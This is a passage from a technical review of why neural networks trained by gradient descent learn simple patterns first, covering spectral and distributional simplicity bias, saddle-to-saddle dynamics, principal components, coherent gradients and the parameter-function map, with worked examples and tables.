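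Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the frequency of functions learned by modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found the same bias. But changes to training that improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies near the examples of each class. Smoothness seems to matter most near the data, where the critical sample ratio of Arpit and colleagues also measures changes of class.

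### Low-order statistics first

Simplicity can also be a property of the information a network uses from the data. The mean of a class is its average image. Its covariance measures how pairs of pixels vary together, for instance whether one tends to be bright when its neighbour is. Higher moments involve three or more pixels at once and can capture features such as edges and outlines. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, propose that a network first tells classes apart by their means, then by their covariances and only later by higher moments. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

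They first worked this out for a perceptron, a single unit that can only draw a straight boundary. The two classes fill two rectangles in a plane, with random noise in all the other input dimensions. At first the perceptron's weights point along m, the difference between the two class means. They then turn towards the classical linear discriminant, C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes. This gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely spread. Finally, fourth-order statistics push the boundary towards the best possible line, which separates the rectangles perfectly.

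To test larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues built imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest keeps only the mean and covariance of the real pictures in each class, and replaces the class with a Gaussian cloud. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic pictures, gave a better imitation, and a diffusion model, a stronger kind of image generator, gave the best. The researchers trained copies of a ResNet-18 from the same starting weights on the real pictures and on each imitation, then tested all of them on real pictures. The copy trained on Gaussian clouds kept pace with the one trained on real pictures for about 50 steps, or roughly an eighth of an epoch. The copy trained on the adversarial networks' pictures kept pace for about 1,000 steps, and the copy trained on the diffusion model's pictures for about 2,000.

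The order also appeared in several other designs, including a vision transformer, and in a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. Small random starting weights could themselves favour low-order statistics, but they can't explain the ResNet-18 result, because that network's weights were large and strongly correlated.

The evidence is stronger for the first stages than for later ones. Refinetti and colleagues could not make imitations that add exactly one order at a time, because no probability distribution has specified moments up to the third or fourth order and, in the relevant sense, nothing beyond. Their two better imitations differ in overall realism, and the results don't show that the network learns third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. The curves for these two imitations also stay together longer than they should if the network used all the third-order information in the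 pictures. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that the network uses only part of that information.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real pictures and testing them on artificial ones as training progressed. If a network relies only on low-order statistics, deleting everything else from the pictures should not reduce its accuracy, and giving pictures of one class the low-order statistics of another should change its answer.

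They deleted the higher-order information using maximum entropy, which means choosing the most random distribution that has the required statistics. If only the mean and covariance are fixed, that distribution is a Gaussian. Gaussian samples can contain impossible pixel values, so for another test set they used an optimisation procedure that keeps every pixel within the valid range. For a first-order test set, they drew each pixel independently from the values that pixel takes in the class. This keeps the average picture but removes all relations between pixels.

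To transplant statistics, they used optimal transport, a way of changing one distribution into another while moving the samples as little as possible. For a picture x from class P, the edited picture is

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q

where m_P and m_Q are the class means and the matrix A stretches and rotates the deviations from the mean so that their covariance matches that of class Q. An edited airplane can still look like an airplane to a person while having the mean and covariance of, say, the frogs. If the edit had no effect, networks would name the target class well under 10 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 all the models exceeded 10 per cent early in training, and ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional design, peaked at over 40 per cent after about 1,000 of its 65,000 steps.

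The loss on the maximum-entropy pictures followed a U shape. It fell early, while the network was learning to use the means and covariances that these pictures share with real ones, and rose later, as the network came to depend on higher-order structure found only in real pictures. By the end, accuracy on the maximum-entropy pictures was often below chance. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on first-order pictures than on second-order ones. Early on, some models classified pictures made of independent pixels more accurately than real ones.

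The rise was much weaker on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. This fits the explanation, because artificial digits with the right means and covariances are still recognisable as digits, so later learning doesn't make them look wrong. Artificial CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like their classes. Model size made little difference. Belrose and colleagues report a related pattern in language models, which learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs early.

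The U shape can be reconciled with the finding that networks retain their early linear part, because the two experiments used different test data. In real pictures, low-order and higher-order cues occur together, so a network can keep giving the same answers as a linear classifier while coming to depend on other features. Performance correlation would not detect this change because it only compares answers.

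### Amplitude before phase

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separates low-order from higher-order information within an image. Any image is a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its crests. In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as close-ups of cloth, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases carry all the higher-order structure, including edges. People rely mostly on phase, so an image made from the phases of a bird image and the amplitudes of a snake image looks like a noisy bird.

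Ricci and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose Fourier phases they had swapped between the classes. At first it did about as well on the swapped patches as on normal ones, so it must have been using amplitude. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on normal ones, which shows that it had begun to use phase. This is another example of the distributional simplicity bias, in which the two kinds of information can be swapped cleanly. It differs from spectral bias, though both use Fourier analysis, because it doesn't depend on whether the waves are coarse or fine.

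They also prove how hard phase is to learn by itself. In their model, a single unit has to distinguish two classes of N-dimensional inputs that have the same mean and covariance and differ only in the phase of one wave. All waves have equal average strength, and SGD sees a new example at every step. As N grows, the unit learns nothing about the relevant directions in far fewer than N³ steps, but finds them in far more than N³ log² N steps if the step size is suitable. Doubling the side of a square grey patch multiplies N by 4 and N³ by 64.

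The cube arises because the signal is weak at the start. A random direction in N dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√N with any given direction. Since the classes differ only in their fourth-order statistics, the loss depends on the fourth power of the overlap, which is about 1/N². If they differed in their second-order statistics, the loss would depend on the square, about 1/N, and SGD could find the difference in a number of steps roughly proportional to N.

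Networks trained on real pictures don't show such a long delay. In natural images, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones, with amplitude falling roughly in proportion to 1/frequency, and this unevenness helps learning. Learning started much later when every amplitude was set to one. Giving both classes the same natural amplitudes, so that again only phase distinguished them, made learning considerably faster than with amplitudes all set to one. The same pattern appeared with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

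Their explanation is that a strong wave amplifies the phase signal it carries. If the wave's variance grows as √N, the 1/N² term in the loss grows to about 1/N, as though the signal were second-order. In the full paper, Ricci and colleagues present the resulting speed-up, to a nearly linear number of steps, as a conjecture, because they have not calculated the effect of random fluctuations during training. Their conference abstract describes it as proved. In a simulation with N = 300, a single unit had aligned with all the strong waves by about 100,000 steps, including those useless for telling the classes apart, but the loss began to fall only after about a million. What a network learns first may therefore not affect its loss or accuracy.

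### Do these meanings agree?

These meanings of "simple" overlap a good deal. Linear functions vary slowly, and for pictures of cloth "amplitude first" is much the same claim as "pairwise statistics first". But *Position* is right that neither spectral bias nor distributional simplicity bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other. Two of the meanings also differ for the perceptron on the two rectangles, which uses statistics of higher and higher order while its boundary stays a straight line.

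Two measures can also rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders. For example, two rules might label a single input number x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first rule labels x positive if it is more than 0.5 from zero and negative otherwise, so the label follows one full wave across the interval. The second rule alternates the label over six equal bands, so the label follows three full waves.

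| Rule | Full waves | Mean of x in each class | Variance of x in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges vs centre | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.58 and 0.08 |
| Alternating bands | 3 | −0.17 and 0.17 | 0.31 and 0.31 |

The first rule is simpler in terms of frequency, and the bands would take nine times as long to learn if the k² rate carried over to these labels. But the order of statistics makes the bands simpler, because their two classes already differ in their means, while the edges and the centre differ only in variance and higher-order statistics. The means are not enough to determine the whole band pattern, but a network can start learning from them.

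A measure based on the size of the smallest network that computes a function disagrees with both in more extreme cases. The parity of d inputs, each 1 or −1, is their product. It is simple by this measure, as it would be by description length. Theodosis explains that a network with at most 4d simple units can compute it, and that ordinary algebra can recover which inputs matter from about 2d examples. But when two or more inputs matter, no linear function has any correlation with the label, and gradient descent typically needs a number of steps exponential in d to learn parity.

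A shared definition of "simple" would have to rank functions before training begins. Otherwise "simple" would just mean "learned first", and the claim that networks learn simple functions first would be circular. The definition would also have to account for both the inputs and the function. Nakkiran and colleagues add that it should ideally imply good generalisation, which none of these measures does by itself.

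One candidate is leap complexity, which *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes as a measure of how hierarchical a target function is. The paper conjectures that SGD's learning time grows as the number of input dimensions raised to a power set by the leap, and proves a version of this for two-layer networks under certain assumptions. Leap complexity meets the first requirement, but it assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions. Natural images don't, and the phase experiments suggest that this matters a lot. The same difference in phase takes around N³ steps to learn when all waves are equally strong but, if the conjecture of Ricci and colleagues is right, not much more than N when the wave that carries it is strong enough.

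## How does gradient descent produce an order?

In the phase experiments, how soon a network learned a difference between classes depended on the strength of the wave that carried it. Linear regression is the simplest model that shows why. In this model, gradient descent learns some features long before others, even though all are equally simple.

### Fast and slow directions

A linear model gives an input with features x₁, x₂ and so on the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and training adjusts the weights to bring this score close to a target. Suppose that the features average zero and do not correlate with one another, that feature j has variance λⱼ, and that the targets come from a true set of weights w*ⱼ. Half the average squared error is then

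L = ½ Σⱼ λⱼ (wⱼ − w*ⱼ)²

Each weight has its own term in this sum, so it changes independently of the others. Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which time t replaces the step count. It moves each weight down the slope of its own term:

dwⱼ/dt = −λⱼ (wⱼ − w*ⱼ)

If the weights start at zero, the solution is

wⱼ(t) = w*ⱼ (1 − e^(−λⱼt))

The weight on a feature with variance λⱼ gets halfway to its target at t = 0.69/λⱼ, which is 0.69 for a variance of 1 and 6.9 for a variance of 0.1. A wrong weight on a feature that barely varies has little effect on the scores, so it adds little to the loss and its gradient is small. When features are correlated, the same law holds for the principal components of the data, which are uncorrelated and ranked by variance.

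When features favor different answers, the order in which a model learns the features also leads to an order in which it learns examples. Suppose two features have variances 1 and 0.1 and true weights 1 and 3, and an example belongs to the positive class if its true score is above zero. Example A has features (1, 0.2) and a true score of 1.6. Example B has features (−1, 0.6) and a true score of 0.8, so it is also positive, but only because the second feature outweighs the first.

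| Time | First weight | Second weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.69 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.97 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.23 | −0.28 |
| 8.1 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.59 | 1.52 | 0.56 |

The model classifies A correctly as soon as training begins. It gets B wrong until about t = 8.1, and for the first two units of time B's score moves away from the right answer. This delay occurs even though the second feature matters almost as much for the labels as the first, accounting for 0.9 units of the variance in the true scores (0.1 × 3²) against 1. The second feature is also no more complex, since both features enter the score in the same way.

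The delay comes entirely from the scale of the second feature. If we divide that feature by its standard deviation and multiply its true weight by the same number, the true scores stay the same, but both features now have variance 1. B's score becomes 0.8(1 − e^(−t)), and the model classifies B correctly from the start.

The same law may explain why separate runs agree. If the weights start at random values instead of zero, the gap between two runs' weights in direction j shrinks in proportion to e^(−λⱼt). The runs therefore agree first along the high-variance directions. If those directions are enough to classify certain examples, both runs will get those examples right early.

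Each weight changes independently of the others here because the loss is squared error and the features are uncorrelated. With cross-entropy, fitting the examples through one feature shrinks the gradient for the others, which is called gradient starvation.

### A second layer

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a linear network with two layers learns. The network still computes only linear functions, but it trains differently from a one-layer network because its output depends on products of weights.

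The analysis assumes whitened inputs, which are transformed so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. A one-layer model learns everything at the same rate on such inputs, so any order in a deeper model must come from its additional layers. The analysis then splits the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the data.

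In the simplest case each mode has one weight in the first layer, a, and one in the second, b. The network represents the mode with strength u = ab, which should end up at s. Gradient flow gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight's speed depends on the size of the other. If the two are equal, the equations combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

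Progress is slow while u is close to zero, speeds up as u grows, and slows again near s. The curve is S-shaped, and if u starts at u₀ it reaches half of s at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Here are the times for a strong mode and a weak one, with τ = 1 and two different starting values:

| Mode strength | Starting value | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
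| 1 | 0.001 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 1.63 | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 |

With the larger starting value, the network has nearly finished learning the strong mode by t = 1.31 but learns little of the weak one before t = 2.35. Between those times, the loss hardly changes. A smaller starting value makes this plateau several times longer but doesn't change how long each mode takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent learned.

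Linear regression has no such waiting period, because every weight starts moving at once. In a one-layer model with rates of 4 and 1, the slower weight has already covered 16 per cent of its distance when the faster one is halfway. Because the two-layer network multiplies weights together, it learns its modes much more nearly in sequence. Its weak mode has covered only 0.8 per cent of its distance when the strong one is halfway.

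The second layer also changes what determines the order. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for one-layer and two-layer networks when the inputs are not white but their main directions line up with the modes. The one-layer rate depends only on the variance of the inputs, while the two-layer rate depends on the correlation between inputs and outputs, so the labels matter too. In the example with A and B, these correlations are 1 and 0.3 (variance times true weight), so the second feature would learn at 0.3 times the speed of the first instead of 0.1 times.

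The exact curves require starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that the curves were still a good approximation when linear networks started from small random weights. A non-linear network with tanh activations behaved similarly on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

### From saddle to saddle

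A saddle is a point where the loss has no slope but is not at a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass. A two-layer linear network is at a saddle when all its weights are zero. Each layer's gradient is zero because it contains the other layer's weights as a factor, but the loss would fall if both layers grew together in the right direction. Training that starts with very small weights begins near this saddle and leaves it slowly. Once the network has learned its strongest mode, it is near another saddle, where the weaker modes are still close to zero.

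*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this account beyond linear networks. It defines a function as simple if a network of the given architecture can compute it with few units, where a unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. By this measure, a linear network grows more complex as its map gains modes, and a network of ReLU units (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) does so as its function gains kinks.

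Zhang, Saxe and Latham begin their argument with the saddles. If a network with one unit has reached its best solution, we can make a wider network that computes the same function, for instance by adding units whose weights are all zero. They prove that the wider network can also have zero gradient at that point, even though it could do better. Large networks therefore contain the solutions of small ones as points where the gradient is zero.

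They also prove that some arrangements of weights persist under training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and function as a single unit. If a unit's weights are all zero, they stay at zero under suitable activation functions. A wide network that starts close to such an arrangement can behave like a narrow one for a long time.

A two-layer linear network gains only one or a few effective units at a time because of the structure of the data. Near a saddle, the weights of all units grow fastest along the strongest mode in the data that the network has not yet learned, so they all line up with it.

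In networks whose units depend on the square of their first-layer weights, including a simplified form of attention, the order comes from differences in the starting weights. A unit grows faster as it gets larger, roughly as dv/dt = v², where v is its size. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the second has reached only 0.004 when the first reaches 1. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.8 by then.

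These two mechanisms should produce different behaviour, and simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirm this. When all modes have equal strength, the plateaus between modes disappear from the linear network but not from the attention model. Adding units hardly affects the linear network, but it shortens the attention model's plateaus, because with more random starting values, the largest ones lie closer together.

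*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) turns the same account into a procedure that predicts when the loss will drop and by how much. The procedure divides the units of a two-layer network into active units and dormant units, whose weights are still close to zero. The residual is the part of the target that the active units do not yet fit. During a plateau, each dormant unit's weights turn towards the direction that makes its output correlate best with the residual, but they remain too small to affect the loss. The first unit to grow large enough becomes active, and the active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling. The process then repeats with the new residual.

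One of their tests is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 20. They represented each number by a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves one at a time, from strongest to weakest. According to the theory, the wait before the network learns a wave is roughly proportional to one over the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes the wait about eight times as long.

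In the theory of Kunin and colleagues, the order depends only on each wave's strength. This implies that a strong high-frequency wave would be learned before a weak low-frequency one, at least in this kind of network. The result of this test looks like spectral bias because the strongest wave also had the lowest frequency.

### How far the proofs reach

Most of these results concern networks with two layers, or networks that compute only linear functions.

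| Work | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Exact learning curves for linear networks with white inputs and specially aligned starting weights | Ordinary data and non-linear networks |
| Zhang, Saxe and Latham | Resting points and persistent arrangements in networks of any depth; growth near the first saddle in two kinds of two-layer network | Whether deep networks visit the saddles in sequence |
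| Kunin and colleagues | Agreement with gradient flow for two-layer networks in which each unit sees one feature, as starting weights shrink to zero | Agreement in general, including for fully connected linear networks |
| *SGD learning on neural networks* | Saddle-to-saddle learning of a class of functions by two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions | Its conjecture about learning time in general |
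| *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* | A bias towards one dominant direction in the deeper layers of ReLU networks as they leave the first saddle | The rest of the sequence |

The last result applies to deep non-linear networks, but the effect it guarantees is modest. In the best direction of escape from the first saddle, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which means at least a factor of two in the sixteenth layer.

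A two-layer tanh network with small starting weights is one known exception. It begins much like a linear network, with its units aligned along one direction, but aligned tanh units are not equivalent to a single unit, so the training dynamics do not lead the network towards the next saddle. Large random starting weights also generally prevent the sequence. In the simulations of Zhang, Saxe and Latham, intermediate starting weights made the plateaus less distinct, though the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

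Practical networks often have smooth loss curves, which Kunin and colleagues suggest may be the sum of many small drops. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a smooth curve would no longer count against it. Evidence about large networks has to come from what they learn at each stage rather than from the shape of the loss curve.

### The best constant answer

Before it learns any feature, a network may learn the optimal constant solution, which is the output that gives the lowest loss if the network must give the same output for every input. With squared loss, this is the average label. If 80 per cent of the pictures show cows and the rest show camels, the best constant output is 0.8 for "cow" and 0.2 for "camel".

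Rubruck and colleagues found that networks approach this output early in training, before they distinguish between inputs. In linear networks, the cause is the bias term, which works like a weight on an extra feature that equals 1 for every example. Because all examples share this feature, it can produce a very strong mode. They prove that, for data with a certain symmetry, this constant mode is the strongest, so the network learns it first. Linear networks without bias terms did not show the effect.

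Convolutional networks went through the constant phase, an early bias towards the average answer, even without bias terms. Rubruck and colleagues traced this to correlations between the pictures themselves. The strongest pattern of similarity among MNIST digits is nearly the same for every picture, so it can act as a constant feature. To remove it, they placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that pictures of different classes no longer overlapped. The networks then skipped the constant phase. People who spent three days learning to match pictures of planets with pictures of plants also showed an early bias towards the average answer, although the experiment could not establish whether the cause was the same.

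When classes differ in size, part of the learning order in this early phase may simply reflect how common each class is. In the example with cows and camels, a network that gives the best constant output calls every picture a cow, so all the cows count as correctly classified and all the camels as wrong before the network has used anything in the pictures.

### Principal components in image networks

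Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that the principal components of the pictures explain much of the shared learning order. They studied very wide linear networks with L layers. Early in training, they prove, each step multiplies the remaining error along principal component j by

1 − μdⱼL

where μ is the learning rate and dⱼ is proportional to the variance of the component. This is the law of linear regression again, only L times as fast. The labels do not affect the rate, which seems to conflict with the analysis of Saxe and colleagues. The difference lies in the width of the layers and the scale of the starting weights. In very wide layers with weights of the usual scale, the factors that the other layers contribute to the gradient stay almost constant early on, so there is no waiting period while they grow.

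As predicted, the weights of linear networks of ordinary width converged sooner along the larger principal components, and separately trained networks also agreed sooner along them. In one test of non-linear convolutional networks, Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 small networks on pictures of small mammals and tested them on copies of the test pictures that kept only the largest principal components. Accuracy on copies with 1 or 10 components peaked after a few epochs and then fell, while accuracy on copies with 100 or 1,000 kept rising for longer. The networks evidently used the largest components first and came to depend on the others later, much as Belrose and colleagues found for low-order statistics.

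They also compared examples using the accessibility score, which is high for examples that networks learn early. The scores from linear and non-linear convolutional networks had a correlation of 0.85. They then trained a linear classifier and found how many principal components it needed to classify each picture correctly. This number had a correlation of −0.93 with accessibility, so networks tended to learn a picture later if it needed more components. The plot of this result shows a moving average of the accessibility scores. If they calculated the correlation from these averages, it overstates the link for individual pictures.

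Whitening gives a more direct test, because it makes all the variances equal. If the differences in variance produce the shared order, whitening the pictures should destroy it. In linear networks, whitening removed most of the correlation between the learning orders of two groups of networks. In the non-linear network VGG-19, whitening CIFAR-10 reduced the correlation much less overall, but halved it for the fifth of the pictures that the networks learned fastest. Principal components therefore explain part of the early order in this network and rather little of the later order.

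Hacohen and Weinshall considered spectral bias as a rival explanation. An example should be easy to fit with a low-frequency function if its nearest neighbours belong to the same class. They measured each example's share of same-class neighbours and compared it with accessibility on four datasets. With distances between raw pixels, the correlations were 0.46, 0.51 and 0.44 on three of the datasets and 0.01 on the fourth, a subset of ImageNet. With distances in the network's last hidden layer, they ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. However, that layer is itself a product of training, so the higher correlations cannot explain why the network learned the examples in that order.

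The principal components also help explain why random labels take longer to fit than true ones. True classes tend to differ along the larger components, whereas random labels force the network to use the small ones. When the inputs were whitened, so that all components had equal variance, two-layer linear networks fitted true and random labels at the same speed.

### Lazy and feature-learning networks

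The contrast between the two laws for linear networks has a counterpart in deep networks. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model on its initial features. In the feature-learning regime, training changes the features themselves. *Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) examines how this difference affects the order in which networks learn examples.

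They controlled the regime with a single number, α. If f is the network's output and f₀ its output before training, they trained the function

f₀ + α(f − f₀)

and divided the learning rate by α². With α = 1 this is ordinary training. With α = 100, a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the weights barely need to move. George and colleagues confirmed that the features of a ResNet-18 stayed almost fixed at α = 100 and changed substantially at α = 1.

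The lazy network also learns more slowly, so George and colleagues trained it for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 200 for the ordinary network. To separate the order of learning from its speed, they compared the two networks at points where their average loss was the same. They divided the training pictures into ten groups by consistency score, an estimate of how often networks classify a picture correctly when they haven't trained on it. Both networks learned the high-scoring pictures first, but the differences between the groups were larger in the ordinary network. In this experiment, feature learning strengthened an order that also appeared without it.

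Label noise gave a similar result. When George and colleagues put wrong labels on 15 per cent of the pictures, each network at first learned only the correctly labelled ones, and its loss on the others rose. The lazy network began to fit the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled pictures had fallen to about 1.5, and the ordinary network when that loss had fallen to about 1.25. The ordinary network also reached a better test loss. Learning the majority first has a drawback, however. On photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird, the ordinary network relied more on the background early in training than the lazy one did.

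To see why the regimes differ, George and colleagues exactly solved a small linear regression model in which each coefficient is half the square of a trainable weight, which makes it resemble a two-layer linear network. How fast the model learns each direction depends on the inputs and the starting weights in the lazy regime, and on the correlation between inputs and labels in the feature-learning regime. With very small starting weights, the feature-learning model finishes learning one direction before making noticeable progress on the next.

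A network can learn the same examples in opposite orders in the lazy and feature-learning regimes. In a case that follows their construction, two training examples each have a feature of their own. The first has a feature value of 2 and a target of 0.5, and the second has a feature value of 1 and a target of 4. If all weights start equal and small, the lazy rates are proportional to the squared feature values, 4 and 1, so the network learns the first example first. The feature-learning rates are proportional to feature value times target, 1 and 4, so it learns the second example first. How easy an example is to learn therefore depends on the training regime as well as the data.

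The CIFAR-10 experiments show no such reversal. The ten groups ranked the same in both regimes, perhaps because in ordinary pictures the directions of large variance are also the ones that predict the class.

### Examples whose gradients agree

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) starts with individual training examples, whereas the analyses so far start with directions in the data and work towards examples. Each example has its own gradient, which determines how the weights should move to reduce the loss on that example. The overall gradient is the sum of these gradients, so it is larger in directions that help many examples than in directions that help only one. The weights move faster in those shared directions, so gradient descent makes the changes that help many examples first.

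A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. A small step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the overall gradient. If m examples have gradients of equal length, the squared length of their sum is m² times that of a single gradient when the gradients are all the same, and m times when they are all at right angles to each other. With 100 examples, the loss would fall 100 times as fast when the gradients are the same as when they are at right angles. Real gradients lie somewhere in between. Chatterjee offers this as a heuristic argument, not a theorem about deep networks.

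*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* gives an example that links this account to the earlier ones. Four training examples each have a private feature, which is zero in the others, and share a fifth feature that predicts the label for all of them. At the start, the average gradient is four times as strong for the shared feature as for any private one. Gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one. A new example with a private feature the model has never seen gets a score of 0.8 times the target, which is enough to classify it correctly. Without the shared feature, gradient descent can only memorise the four training examples, and the new example gets a score of 0.

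In a linear model that starts from zero with squared loss, the initial gradient of each example is minus its input times its label. The overall gradient is therefore, up to sign, the correlation between inputs and labels, which also sets the strength of a mode in the analysis of Saxe and colleagues. Mode strength in this model is thus closely related to the coherence between the gradients of different examples. Gradients have the advantage that one can measure them in any network, including those with no simple modes.

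Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST by randomising the labels of 25 to 100 per cent of the training examples. Mislabelled examples should share fewer useful changes, so the network should learn them more slowly. It did, and it also learned the correctly labelled examples more slowly as their number fell. Direct measurements of the gradients also supported the idea but were less conclusive, partly because they covered only 400 examples and 600 weights.

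*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* reports stronger evidence from ImageNet. The experimenters made one dataset of 500,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 reliably learned early and another of 500,000 that it learned late. When they trained new networks on each dataset, the gradients agreed considerably more on the photographs learned early. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a network fits a single "hard" photograph as quickly as an "easy" one, since an easy photograph's advantage would come from other photographs like it.

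They also changed training itself by replacing the average of each weight's gradients from three small batches with the median, so that a large gradient in only one batch has little effect. When half the training images were pure noise, ordinary SGD fitted all the images, while the median version learned only the real ones. This is better evidence than a correlation because suppressing the directions on which batches disagree prevented the memorisation that normally comes late in training and kept most of the other learning.

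The same work uses the two ImageNet datasets to argue against the idea that SGD explores functions in order of complexity. If it did, the late photographs should lie near the boundaries between classes, and a network trained on them should easily classify the early ones. But such a network classified only 17 per cent of early test photographs correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on early photographs. Poor labels could also explain this result. Late photographs probably include many with wrong or ambiguous labels, as Guo found for photographs that networks misclassify, and a network trained on such labels would do badly on any test.

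Agreement between gradients also changes during training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that once the network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, their gradients shrink, and a small set of difficult examples then strongly influences the overall gradient. It also quotes later work by Chatterjee and Zielinski, who concluded that the link between gradient alignment and generalisation "is complicated". An example may therefore be learned late because it shares little with the rest, but affect the weights most once the rest have stopped contributing.

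## Is the source the optimiser, the architecture or the data?

The derivations for gradient descent hold for particular networks and data, so they can't show whether the optimiser, the architecture or the data matters most. The case for the architecture is that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions before training. The case for the optimiser is that gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, and that other optimisers behave differently. The learner may also contribute little, with simple patterns coming first because natural data contain so many of them.

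### Random weights and simple functions

Each setting of a network's weights determines the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings can give the same function, so some functions may turn up far more often than others when we draw the weights at random.

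To measure how much more often some functions occur than others, one experiment randomly sampled a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single output of 0 or 1. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. When the functions were ranked by frequency, their frequencies were roughly proportional to one over their rank, and on the fitted curve the most common function accounts for about 1 per cent of draws. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice.

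The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues scored each string with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings that a compression program can shorten, and all the high-probability functions had low scores. This fits a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of function f under random weights, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The bound is an upper limit, so complex functions must be rare, but simple ones may be rare too. It also doesn't prove that a network has a bias, which is why the sampling was necessary.

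Almost all ReLU networks have this bias, so it is hard to tell whether the bias or something else about them makes them generalise well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoided this problem by using ten-layer tanh networks, in which drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias generalised much worse on simple target functions, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

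Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a single function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then all the functions of that complexity together have a probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, the bias and the growth in the number of functions cancel, so random weights are as likely to give a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 120. With α = 0.8, they are about a million times as likely to give one of complexity 120. Mingard and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancelled in the strongly biased network.

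This experiment does not completely isolate the architecture, because training started from the same wide or narrow distribution of weights. Changing that distribution affected the optimiser's starting point as well as the preference among functions. But a calculation without the optimiser predicted most of the result. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that functions of that complexity fit the training examples. The product closely matched the complexity of the functions that a variant of SGD found when it first reached zero training error. SGD therefore behaved roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the data, though Mingard and colleagues allow that it may add its own biases, especially by learning features.

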